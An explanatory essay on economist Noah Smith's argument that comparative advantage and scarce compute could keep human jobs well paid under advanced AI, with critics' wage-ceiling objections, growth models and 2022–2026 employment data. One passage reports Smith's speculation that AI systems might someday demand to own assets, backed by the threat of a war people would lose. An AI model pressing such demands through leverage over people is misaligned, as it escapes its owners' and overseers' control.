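# Noah Smith on jobs, growth and risk under advanced AI

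## Who Noah Smith is and how his comparative-advantage argument works

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter about economics, technology and geopolitics. In March 2024 he argued that even if AI becomes better than people at every task, most people could still hold well-paid jobs, because there will never be enough computing power to use AI for everything. The argument drew a lot of criticism. Smith once dismissed the prospect of AI killing people on a vast scale, but he now calls AI-enabled bioterrorism the most pressing danger to humanity.

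Smith studied physics at Stanford, earned a PhD in economics at the University of Michigan and became an assistant professor of finance at Stony Brook University. In Noahpinion's *Life Update* (2016), he recalled that he first thought of doing the PhD so that he could write about economics for the public. He left academia that year for Bloomberg's opinion section. According to *Why I left Bloomberg* (Smith, 2025), his newsletter began as a side project in late 2020, and he left Bloomberg about a year later to write it full time.

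In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, Smith describes his newsletter as explicitly techno-optimist. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that, Fortune (2023) reported, attacked trust and safety measures, sustainability and tech ethics as enemies of progress. Smith endorsed the manifesto, then wrote *Thoughts on techno-optimism* to explain where he differed. He distinguishes passive optimists, who expect technology to advance and improve life whatever people do, from active optimists, who expect this only if people choose the right policies. He considers himself mostly an active optimist. Dave Karpf, a critic who writes the newsletter The Future, Now and Then, thought this made him a "tech pragmatist", though Smith had not yet realized it. In Smith's economics of AI, too, a good result depends partly on who owns the machines and what governments do.

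### The 2022 essay: AI takes over tasks

Smith first wrote at length about AI and jobs in *Generative AI: autocomplete for everything* (2022), a joint essay with an OpenAI engineer who writes under the pen name roon. They argued that the fear of replacement was probably mostly unwarranted, because technology tends to take over some of the tasks within a job and leave the rest to the worker. A metalworker in the 1700s spent much of the day beating metal into shape by hand. Two centuries later, a metalworker spent it directing machine tools and produced far more. Smith and roon drew on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that breaks jobs into tasks. In this model, a new technology can raise workers' output at the tasks they already do, push them toward different tasks, or create new tasks. Whether workers gain depends on which effect is largest.

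Smith and roon based their predictions about office work on the AI tools of the day. GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code to a programmer, who still had to decide what the program was for and fix the mistakes. Midjourney generated pictures from written descriptions, often with errors such as the wrong number of fingers, and the artist chose among versions and repaired the details. Smith and roon called this pattern a "sandwich," in which a person gives the prompt, the AI produces a menu of options, and the person picks one and edits it. Smith expected to write his own columns this way, giving the software a list of bullet points to expand in his style and then revising the result.

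Most of the essay's optimism therefore rests on AI having different skills from people, such as being good at recalling syntax and bad at drawing hands. Where their skills differ, people and AI make each other more productive, and wages rise. The essay concedes that later systems might beat people at everything, and for that case it already includes a short version of the comparative-advantage argument as a fallback.

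In a September 2023 Noahpinion post on the "Revenge of the Normies", Smith suggested that generative AI could narrow the gap between skilled and less skilled workers that had opened since 1980. He compared older software to a shovel, which rewards a strong back, and generative AI to a steam shovel, which makes a strong back less important. He cited five studies from that year. One, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examined customer-support staff who received an AI assistant. The least skilled fifth resolved 35% more cases per hour, while the most skilled showed no gain. Assisted agents with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. In another study, on law exams, students at the bottom of the class improved greatly with GPT-4, while those at the top did worse.

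The studies support a narrower conclusion than the post's title. They measured performance on set tasks, mostly over short periods, and a smaller gap in performance does not necessarily lead to a smaller gap in pay. The steam-shovel comparison also implies that if AI can make top lawyers' skills less scarce and so less valuable, a stronger AI could do the same to everyone's skills. Smith has to address that case in his next argument.

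### The 2024 argument: AI is better at everything

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, responds to a belief he kept hearing from engineers and investors in San Francisco, that automation leaves people competing for an ever smaller set of tasks, which lowers their wages. He gives the usual historical reply that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and that new occupations such as dance therapist appeared faster than machines took over old ones. But that reply is weak if machines can learn the new occupations too, and Smith does not rest his case on it. He accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every conceivable task and makes this his starting assumption, whereas the 2022 essay had treated it as a future possibility.

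Smith's argument uses three terms. A producer has an absolute advantage (Smith also calls this competitive advantage) in a task when it does the task better than another producer. The opportunity cost of using a resource for one thing is the value of its best alternative use. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if it does the task worse.

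An example from the economist Josh Hendrickson's *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) shows how the last two fit together. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas with all her time, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter of one, so Adam has the comparative advantage in carrots. If both split their time evenly, they grow 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas between them. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends four-fifths of her time on bananas, their total rises to 10 carrots and 4 bananas.

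Smith stresses that everyone has a comparative advantage in something. This is true except when two producers face exactly the same trade-off. Adam's comparative advantage determines what he should grow, but how well he lives also depends on the price. Any price between two and four carrots per banana leaves both growers better off than they would be alone, but Adam does much better at one end of that range than at the other.

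Smith illustrates the argument with a venture capitalist named Marc, who types faster than any secretary he could hire. Marc hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals, which are worth much more. The secretary has a job despite being worse than Marc at both typing and deals. Smith and roon had used the example in 2022, borrowing it from Greg Mankiw's textbook, and Mankiw had taken it from Paul Samuelson.

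The secretary keeps the job because there is only one Marc and his time is limited. If Marc could copy himself for less than a secretary's salary, a copy would do the typing. Smith calls a limit that applies to one kind of producer but not another a producer-specific constraint. His case for human jobs requires AI to face such a constraint too.

### Why compute, and what a doctor is worth

Smith rejects energy as the constraint that limits only AI, because people need energy too. If it were scarce, the owners of AI could in principle use their greater wealth to outbid households for it. Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, is also finite at any moment, but human brains and muscles use none of it, so a shortage of chips limits AI without limiting human labor.

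Smith acknowledges in the full post on Noahpinion that this distinction would fail if anyone could make more compute simply by adding energy. He doubts it is that easy, and points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so he infers that bottlenecks specific to chipmaking must explain the rise. Rock's Law supports his argument less than it appears to, because it tracks the price of a factory, and for decades each new generation of factories made computation cheaper. Costly factories may slow the growth of compute without making it scarce enough to protect anyone's job.

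In Smith's example, one gigaflop of compute, his toy unit of AI capacity, can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it on the patient is a net loss of $1,000. The human doctor gives up very little by seeing the patient, since anything else she could do with the hour is worth much less. So the AI does the engineering, the human sees the patient, and together they produce $2,200.

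If the human doctor could produce nothing of value outside medicine, the $2,000 that the gigaflop earns elsewhere could fall to $800 before she lost the patient, because $800 plus her $200 equals the $1,000 that the AI would produce as a doctor. Below $800, it makes sense to give the patient to the AI. So the example works only while each additional unit of compute has a better use elsewhere.

In an update to the post, Smith answered technologists' usual objection that compute will become extremely cheap. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society demands more of what AI produces, which raises the value of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of spending AI on lesser tasks therefore keeps rising and can't fall to zero however abundant AI becomes, so he tells critics that naming bigger numbers doesn't defeat the argument.

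He is right that a finite supply always leaves some use unserved, but that doesn't mean the unserved use is worth more than $800. That would require demand for AI to keep pace with the supply of compute. The update gives a plausible account of prosperity but not the estimate the argument needs of how fast demand and supply will grow. Much of the later dispute over the post is about this step.

### Why pay might rise

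Having a job doesn't guarantee good pay, and Smith's case for high pay depends on customers being rich. If AI made the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, he writes, society would soon be extremely rich, and at a GDP of $10 million per person (in 2024 dollars) rich people would not hesitate to spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's visit. Hairdressers and doctors would then earn several times what they earn now for much the same work.

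American output per person was roughly $85,000 in 2024. It would reach $10 million in about 26 years at 20% annual growth, and in about 50 years at 10%. Smith was more cautious about the faster rate in a later podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*. He said that even one year of growth above 20% was unlikely within the next two decades, because of regulation, land use and the need to build physical things.

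Smith's prices also imply, though he does not say so, that a hairdresser could buy far more than one can now and still fall a long way behind the average. A $300 haircut takes about the same share of a $10 million income as a $2.55 haircut takes of an $85,000 income today. "High-paying" in the post's title therefore has to mean high by the standards of 2024.

### How strong the claim is, and what worries him

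Smith wrote that it was "possible — perhaps even likely" that the vast majority of people would have good jobs in such a world. He spent a whole section of the post explaining that this was not guaranteed, discussing the fate of horses after the motor car and the danger that AI would price people out of energy. When he reposted the piece in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken him to promise good jobs however capable AI became. Some of his own sentences invited that reading. The 2022 essay said flatly that there would always be something for humans to do, and the 2024 update said that no amount of abundance could overturn the principle. His considered claim, however, is that comparative advantage can keep people in well-paid work if something limits AI that does not limit people.

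Smith sounds surer about the present than about the long run. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) described human labor as alive and well. But when Benzell and Fradkin introduced him as an optimist about employment, he replied that he was "pretty uncertain" about it. He said he was optimistic that people would find ways to redistribute the proceeds of AI so that everyone had a good life, provided that human society kept control of them. In the 2024 post, he had instead hoped that people would earn their share through wages.

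The 2024 post closes with three worries that would remain even if the main argument were correct. One is inequality. Most workers might keep their jobs and get a modest raise while the few people who own the chips, data centers and models become richer than anyone in history. Smith doubts that doctors and hairdressers would be content with a 10% raise in a world of quadrillionaires. He had warned in his earlier "Revenge of the Normies" post that access to computing hardware could become a source of wealth even as AI reduced differences in skill.

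Another problem is the pain of adjustment. Comparative advantage can shift quickly as AI improves, but people retrain slowly, as they did in the American Rust Belt when factory work disappeared. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine, then people returning to it a decade later because AI has become more valuable in other uses. By then, medical schools would have declined. His numerical example leaves this problem out because it compares choices within a single hour and assumes that a trained doctor is available whenever it makes economic sense to use one.

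His last worry is that people might not always own AI. The post assumes they do, so all the profits go to humans, who can spend them on haircuts and doctor's visits. But Smith notes that AI might one day successfully demand to own its means of production. Asked in the podcast interview whether the law should let AI systems hold assets in their own names, he said it would be a mistake to allow this before they act as if they want it. Once they do want it, he thought, people might have to agree, because the alternative could be a war that people would lose.

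## Objections and formal models: when comparative advantage fails to protect wages

Comparative advantage determines which work people should do, but not what the work will pay. Many of Smith's critics accept his reasoning about comparative advantage but disagree with him about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) points out that anyone can find a job by agreeing to work for little enough. He grants that people and AI would both gain from specializing and trading, but argues that the gain to people could be too small to buy food.

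*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026), a reply to the essayist David Oks, extends the complaint to a broader kind of optimism among economists. It argues that they use a correct statement about production to predict that ordinary people will be fine, even though the statement does not determine how many jobs there will be, how well they will pay or who will own the systems that produce the wealth.

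### The wage ceiling

If AI can do a worker's job, an employer will pay the worker no more than it would cost to have AI do the same work. This limit is the wage ceiling:

wage ceiling = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to match an hour of human work

Smith does not make this calculation, but it can be done with the numbers in his doctor example. The human doctor is a fifth as productive as a gigaflop, so a fifth of a gigaflop does as much as an hour of her work. When a gigaflop costs $2,000, which is what it earns in engineering, the ceiling on her hourly pay is $400. That is more than the $200 her appointment is worth, so competition from AI does not hold down her pay. If the price of a gigaflop fell to $500, the ceiling would fall to $100, and at $50 a gigaflop it would be $10.

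In the original example, the doctor lost the patient once a gigaflop's other uses were worth less than $800, because the gigaflop could not be divided. If employers can buy compute in any amount, she can always keep the patient by charging less, so cheap compute lowers her pay instead of putting her out of work.

Comparative advantage still helps determine which job a worker should choose, because the compute needed to match an hour of human work differs from task to task. She does best where AI needs the most compute to replace her. If AI needed half a gigaflop to match an hour of the doctor's work as a nurse, she should switch to nursing, where her hourly wage ceiling at $50 a gigaflop would be $25 instead of $10. Neither job would pay well, because the price of compute limits the wage in both.

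The ceiling also limits Smith's argument that rich customers will pay high prices. Even a patient who can afford a $2,000 doctor's visit has no reason to pay for one if AI offers an equally good visit for $10. Rich customers raise wages only if they prefer to deal with a person, or if their spending makes compute expensive.

### Will compute stay expensive enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, doubted that computing power would become scarce enough to protect human jobs. In *AI #56* (2024), he accepted that if there were too few gigaflops for all the engineering that AI could do, a gigaflop would sell for a little under $2,000 and people would go on being doctors. But he put the actual price at about three cents, which would have to rise more than 60,000-fold to reach the figure in Smith's example. He thought that at that price most people could not afford a phone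 or a computer.

A real AI doctor might need far more than one gigaflop, so the 60,000 is not a forecast. But the comparison shows that the example implicitly assumes the compute needed to replace a person will cost at least as much as the person does. Mowshowitz saw the cost of that compute falling, because hardware and algorithms improve every year and very capable AI could improve them further. Nvidia had just claimed that its new Blackwell chips, when grouped together, were 25 times as power-efficient as earlier ones.

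Smith usually replies that growing wealth keeps raising AI's opportunity cost. That explains why comparative advantage would survive, but Mowshowitz was asking about the price of compute.

That price depends on the value of the last unit of compute in use. Suppose some gigaflops design cancer drugs and earn $1 million each. Once drug design has enough compute, the next gigaflops go to engineering, then to uses worth only $50. In a competitive market, every gigaflop then sells for about $50, including those designing drugs, and the human doctor can charge at most $10. Smith emphasizes that wealth drives up the value of AI's most productive uses, but to support wages it has to drive up the value of the least productive use that still gets compute.

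The amount of compute needed per task also matters. If better algorithms halve it every year, the price of compute has to double every year to keep the ceiling on wages where it is. Some increase is plausible, because better algorithms let each gigaflop do more work, which makes it worth more to buyers. But the higher price fully offsets the fall in compute per task only if buyers want twice as much AI work at the old price. The dispute therefore depends on whether demand for AI work can grow as fast as chipmakers and programmers expand the supply.

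Neither man estimates both rates, but the record favors Mowshowitz. Demand for computing grew enormously in recent decades, and its price fell anyway. Smith needs a reason to expect AI to reverse this pattern. Greater wealth alone isn't a sufficient reason, because the world was also getting richer during those decades.

A low ceiling on dollar wages would do less harm if prices fell as fast as wages. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* argued that the outcome depends on which falls faster. Cheap AI would probably lower the price of software and medical advice. Food and housing are less likely to get cheaper because they need land and energy, which data centers also need.

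### Horses and the competition for energy

Smith calls the fate of horses the most important and frightening limit on his argument. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. In the full post on Noahpinion, he explains that horses needed city land for stables and people's time for care, and both became more valuable in other uses. He says food was not the main problem, since calories were becoming cheaper.

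Smith expects people to compete with AI for energy. If the owners of AI outbid everyone else for it, other people might be unable to afford even food. He mentions two partial precedents in which markets sent a local resource to richer buyers far away. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

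Smith gave two answers in 2024. One was his point about bottlenecks in chipmaking, and the other was that governments would step in by limiting the resources AI could use or by taxing its owners. He wrote that a world in which a few people own everything and everyone else dies makes a good classroom example, but that real societies seem not to allow it.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), the blogger Steve Newman questioned Smith by email about chipmaking bottlenecks. Newman imagined a ruler of the planet who cares only about increasing material wealth, and asked why that ruler would feed and house human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and a farm robot could clear the ground for a factory. The supply of chips may be fixed this year, but over decades it depends on investment. Newman suggested that the opportunity cost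 of not building more factories would outweigh the opportunity cost that keeps people employed.

Smith replied that he did not know whether investment could keep expanding compute this way, and that it depended on technology. He also agreed with Newman that if the newest kind of chip factory became too expensive, companies could keep building the previous kind. This concession further weakens his use of Rock's Law, since the number of chips could keep growing even if the chips stopped improving.

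The two men ended up agreeing on most of the logic. If something naturally limits how much of the world's resources can usefully go into AI, comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for people. If nothing does, governments could create a limit by restricting data centers' energy use, or they could share out the wealth so that people would not need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. They still disagreed about whether a serious natural limit would appear. Newman did not expect one, while Smith thought it might.

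### Limits on data centers

In his introduction to the 2026 repost, Smith gives government limits a more prominent place in his argument. He lists two constraints that could apply to AI but not to people: a shortage of compute, and restrictions on the energy, land and other resources that data centers may use. He writes that both amount to a restriction on data centers. He now describes the economic danger of AI more as the loss of land and energy that people need than as the loss of jobs. He favors some kind of law to protect those resources, though perhaps not the hard cap that he says Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

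This makes his optimism depend partly on policy. Unless bottlenecks in chipmaking are severe enough to make a law unnecessary, governments would have to bring about the "plentiful, high-paying jobs", and Smith's post is then more a proposal than a prediction. He had considered government action before 2026. The 2024 post left open whether governments would need to act, and in his emails to Newman that month he called a limit on data centers' energy "the one simple super-regulation" that would keep AI from crowding people out.

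The rule may be less simple than that, because a limit on energy does not fix the amount of work AI can do. If chips and algorithms become ten times as efficient, data centers can do ten times as much work with the same electricity. The wage ceiling could then keep falling, leaving people with affordable energy but badly paid jobs. To hold wages up, a government would have to keep tightening the limit or restrict compute directly. Either would give up some of the growth that was supposed to make the doctor's and hairdresser's customers rich.

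Smith has also supported providing for people in ways that don't depend on wages. In the emails, he suggested nationalizing all natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would have the same result in the long run.

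Such a fund is attractive because its income would rise just when people needed it. If data centers bid up the price of energy, the public would profit as the energy's owner. But the fund would collect most of the gains only if natural resources were the main thing in short supply. If chips or the best AI models were scarcer, their owners would take the profits, and governments would need the tax on AI owners that Smith mentioned in his post. Both policies could give people a good income even if their work was worth little, but not through the high-paying jobs in his title.

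### What the formal models assume

Barnett starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labor, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labor becomes more plentiful. Barnett assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can substitute for people in every task, so building more of it has the same effect as adding workers.

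For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, wages fall by about 60% when labor grows tenfold and capital doesn't grow. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started. Barnett thinks capital could grow more slowly than labor, since the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking.

He recognizes that AGI would also help build capital and invent new technology, so his long-run argument relies on land and other resources that investment cannot increase. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. A tenfold increase in both labor and capital on the same land then lowers wages by about a fifth. Technology would have to improve by about a quarter to offset the loss.

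Barnett thinks technology might improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, he expects wages to fall as they did in farming societies when the population outgrew the land. There, hunger eventually reduced the number of workers, which stopped wages from falling further. With AGI, wages could keep falling to the cost of the energy that runs an AI worker, which may be less than a person needs to survive.

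He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. The odds are his own judgment, since the equations don't give a date. His argument about the ultimate limits of technology does little to support the 20-year figure, which depends much more on AI growing faster than factories and roads.

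The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh allow for a gradual transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). According to the abstract, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #56*, they divide human work into small tasks and assume that machines take over ever more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, while new capital makes them more productive there. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

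Smith recommended the paper in an update to his post. In his reading, as long as a few tasks need a person, those tasks limit output, and better machines make the people who do them more valuable. Once machines take over the last task, people are no longer essential and become a poor substitute for machines. Workers and capital then earn the same return, and skilled workers lose the extra pay their skills brought. Smith concludes that wages would fall suddenly and steeply, but not to zero, because comparative advantage would still give people something useful to do.

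His reading fits the wage ceiling, since in both cases a worker earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. It fits the title of his post less well, because the post assumes that AI is better than people at every task, and in this model that is the point at which wages collapse. He notes that the model is only one account of how the economy works and that whether wages soar or crash depends on an edge case. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the paper and thought its conclusions were obvious once the assumptions were explicit. But the suddenness of the fall is a useful result, because if wages can keep rising until machines take over the last few tasks, healthy wages today are weak evidence of what would happen after that.

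Even if wages held up or rose, the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, could shrink toward zero. Suppose that 100 units of compute could match all the work people do, and that employers pay people the full ceiling. If the world has 100 units of compute, workers earn half of the combined income of labor and compute. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%. The price of compute doesn't change these shares, because it raises or lowers both incomes in the same proportion. Smith worries about this inequality at the end of his post.

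### Tabarrok's defense of human labor

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the newsletter Maximum Progress, argued the optimistic side in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025). Many readers responded by asking about horses. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he gave several reasons why people are in a better position. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but people and AI have different strengths, so they can specialize and trade. People can also become more productive by using new technology and equipment, which horses could not do. And people own the AI, so they will spend the profits on things they want, including goods and services other people can produce.

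The point about ownership is strong, because horses had no money and no say in how anyone spent it. But owners of AI will hire people only where they prefer a human or where a human is cheaper, and the wage ceiling still applies to people hired because they are cheaper. Some demand for human company and performers would surely survive, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to employ most of the population. People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than farms and cities once needed.

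The argument depends more on Tabarrok's claim about different strengths. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* concedes a related point, that a worker is in trouble if the job is just a collection of tasks that AI does well. A person who contributes something AI can't easily reproduce is safer, because matching an hour of that work takes a great deal of compute or can't be done at all. This is a good reason for optimism while AI is still bad at some things, but it is less reassuring in the case Smith set out to defend, where AI is better at everything and may need very little compute to do it.

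A commenter on Tabarrok's earlier essay objected that Tabarrok never argued AGI would stay too expensive to replace people. Tabarrok acknowledges that higher wages are not guaranteed and that his case rests on plausibility and history, not mathematical proof. He also notes that Mowshowitz and Barnett basically accept his literal claim that human labor will keep some value. However, they think people's labor may be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

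## What the data say about his views on jobs and growth

On September 7, 2026, Labor Day, Smith argued in Noahpinion that AI was still not destroying jobs. His main evidence was the prime-age employment rate, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which was close to its record high. Software developers made up a growing share of the workforce even though AI now wrote much of their code. There were about as many translators as in 2022. He added that tariffs and the Iran war had probably hurt employment, so it was hard to see what could be hiding large job losses from AI.

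He also cited a Census Bureau survey of companies. Of those using AI, 44% reported that it enhanced work an employee already did, 10% that it had taken over an employee's task, and 11% that it had introduced a task nobody had done before. Most reported no change in total employment, and more reported an increase than a decrease. A 2026 study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that companies that adopted more AI tended to hire more people, even for entry-level jobs.

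The company evidence is weaker than the national figures. A growing company is more likely both to hire and to buy new software, so its hiring may have little to do with AI. It may also take customers from a rival that then cuts staff. Smith acknowledges that the survey counts companies instead of jobs.

### How automation can create work

Smith explains these figures with Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based framework, which he and roon drew on in 2022. In a 2019 paper, the two economists distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over workers' tasks; a productivity effect, in which lower costs increase demand for the tasks people still do; and a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people.

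Suppose a translation agency handles 100 documents a month, and each takes ten hours. AI takes over the drafting and leaves four hours of human work per document, so the agency needs 400 hours instead of 1,000. If lower prices then double its orders, it needs 800. If clients also buy a new service that takes 300 hours, such as adapting advertisements for each country, it needs 1,100, more than before AI. The framework does not guarantee that new orders and services will replace the 600 hours lost.

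Smith thinks that new tasks are probably matching or slightly exceeding those AI has replaced. Software engineers, for instance, spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to ask for, checking the result and fitting it into products. He complains that critics of AI, including Acemoglu, often just assume that the new tasks it creates will be harmful, such as misinformation and cybercrime.

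That complaint doesn't explain Acemoglu's best-known estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years:

share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × average cost saving = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

He took the cost saving from early experiments with AI assistants. The calculation covers savings on existing tasks and leaves out gains from useful new ones, so its estimate is small even without any assumption about harmful tasks. If new tasks matter as much as Smith believes, the estimate is too low. It also relies on what AI could do in about 2023, and AI agents now complete much longer pieces of work. But doubling all three inputs would raise the total only to about 5%, or half a percentage point a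 year.

In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (2025), Smith finds it odd that Acemoglu expects AI to destroy jobs without doing much for productivity, but the two predictions are consistent. If AI were only slightly cheaper than the agency's translators, it could still take the 600 hours, but prices would barely fall, so few new orders would follow. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation, at least while some tasks still need people.

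### The evidence on young workers

The prime-age rate excludes people under 25, so it misses most of the workers in the strongest evidence against Smith. In mid-2025, several writers blamed AI for a weak job market for new college graduates. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025) reproduces Smith's reply that most of the deterioration came before generative AI. He credited Martha Gimbel of The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, with pointing this out.

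*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses better data. They published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later. Their records come from the payroll company ADP and cover a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, divide them into five groups, and follow employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

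By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, on an index starting at 100). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew 6%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with Smith that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

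The gap comes from weaker hiring, since exposed young workers did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves.

Smith answered the 2025 version in Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*. He could see no reason for AI to hurt only the young. He wrote that a manager who needed fewer programmers might stop recruiting 22-year-olds but would not rush to hire 40-year-olds, yet employment of older programmers was growing. Pay had not fallen either, though it should have if demand for workers had dropped. In any three-year period some group does worse than the rest, and Smith suspected that the economists had found such a group and blamed AI.

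The later data weaken most of this reply. The group kept falling further behind for another year, which probably would not have happened if it had done badly by chance. Employment of older workers can grow without companies rushing to hire them, as long as fewer workers leave. Hiring rates have fallen at every age since 2022, but so have the rates at which people leave. Smith also asked the economists to try other measures of exposure, including one by Felten and colleagues. The 2026 version does so, and the gap remains. His point about wages is harder to dismiss, although the figures cover only base pay, and companies often stop hiring before they cut salaries.

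Smith added a possible explanation from the economist Joshua Gans, that AI may substitute for formal education, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while making experience more valuable. This fits the 2026 update, in which employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on skills learned through practice.

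Education also causes the biggest problem for the study. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the economists account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference shrinks to about 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which they cannot statistically distinguish from zero. Perhaps graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if Gans is right, AI hurts graduates because of what they learned in college, and controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

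Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Still, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

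Smith was right about total employment but too quick to dismiss the trouble facing entry-level workers. Brynjolfsson now takes a similar view. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he expects unemployment in 2030 to look unremarkable but warns that companies that stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced staff. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects many workers to face lower wages and costly career changes.

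### A smaller share for labor

Employment can stay high while workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) cited reporting by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that wages were a declining share of national income and corporate profits a growing one. Ip thought this division explained people's unhappiness with the economy better than GDP growth did. Krugman was less sure, but he thought inequality was coming less from differences in education and more from concentrated ownership of capital.

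The falling share of income going to wages matters for Smith's claim about new tasks. In the passage he quotes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, directly raises that share. If new tasks were outpacing displacement and nothing else had changed, the share should be rising.

But the fall in the labor share does not by itself show that AI is displacing workers. The share was declining long before ChatGPT, and profits can rise because companies face less competition. The AI boom can also lower the share without automating any task, because chipmakers' profits count as national income. Pay can rise even while the share falls, if total income grows fast enough. The decline is stronger evidence against Smith's hope of broadly shared gains than against his view that people will have jobs.

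None of these numbers tests Smith's 2024 argument that comparative advantage could protect people from AI that beats them at everything. In his Labor Day post, he attributes high employment to things AI still can't do well. He bets that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track, because agents that act more independently will also be less reliable from a human point of view. That is a reason to expect work for people as long as AI needs their help. Testing the 2024 argument would require an occupation in which AI was better at every task, including supervision, and people still earned good pay because the computing power was worth more elsewhere.

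### Has intelligence reached diminishing returns?

Smith nevertheless wrote in July 2026, in the Noahpinion post *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, that AGI or even superintelligence was "certainly here", though stronger in some areas than others. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet most people still commuted, worked at a computer and collected a paycheck, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

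Smith considers diminishing returns to intelligence as one explanation. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. Smith suggests that people may already be close to the limit at some kinds of judgment. A great mathematician seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch, and AI may never do much better than thoughtful people at choosing restaurants.

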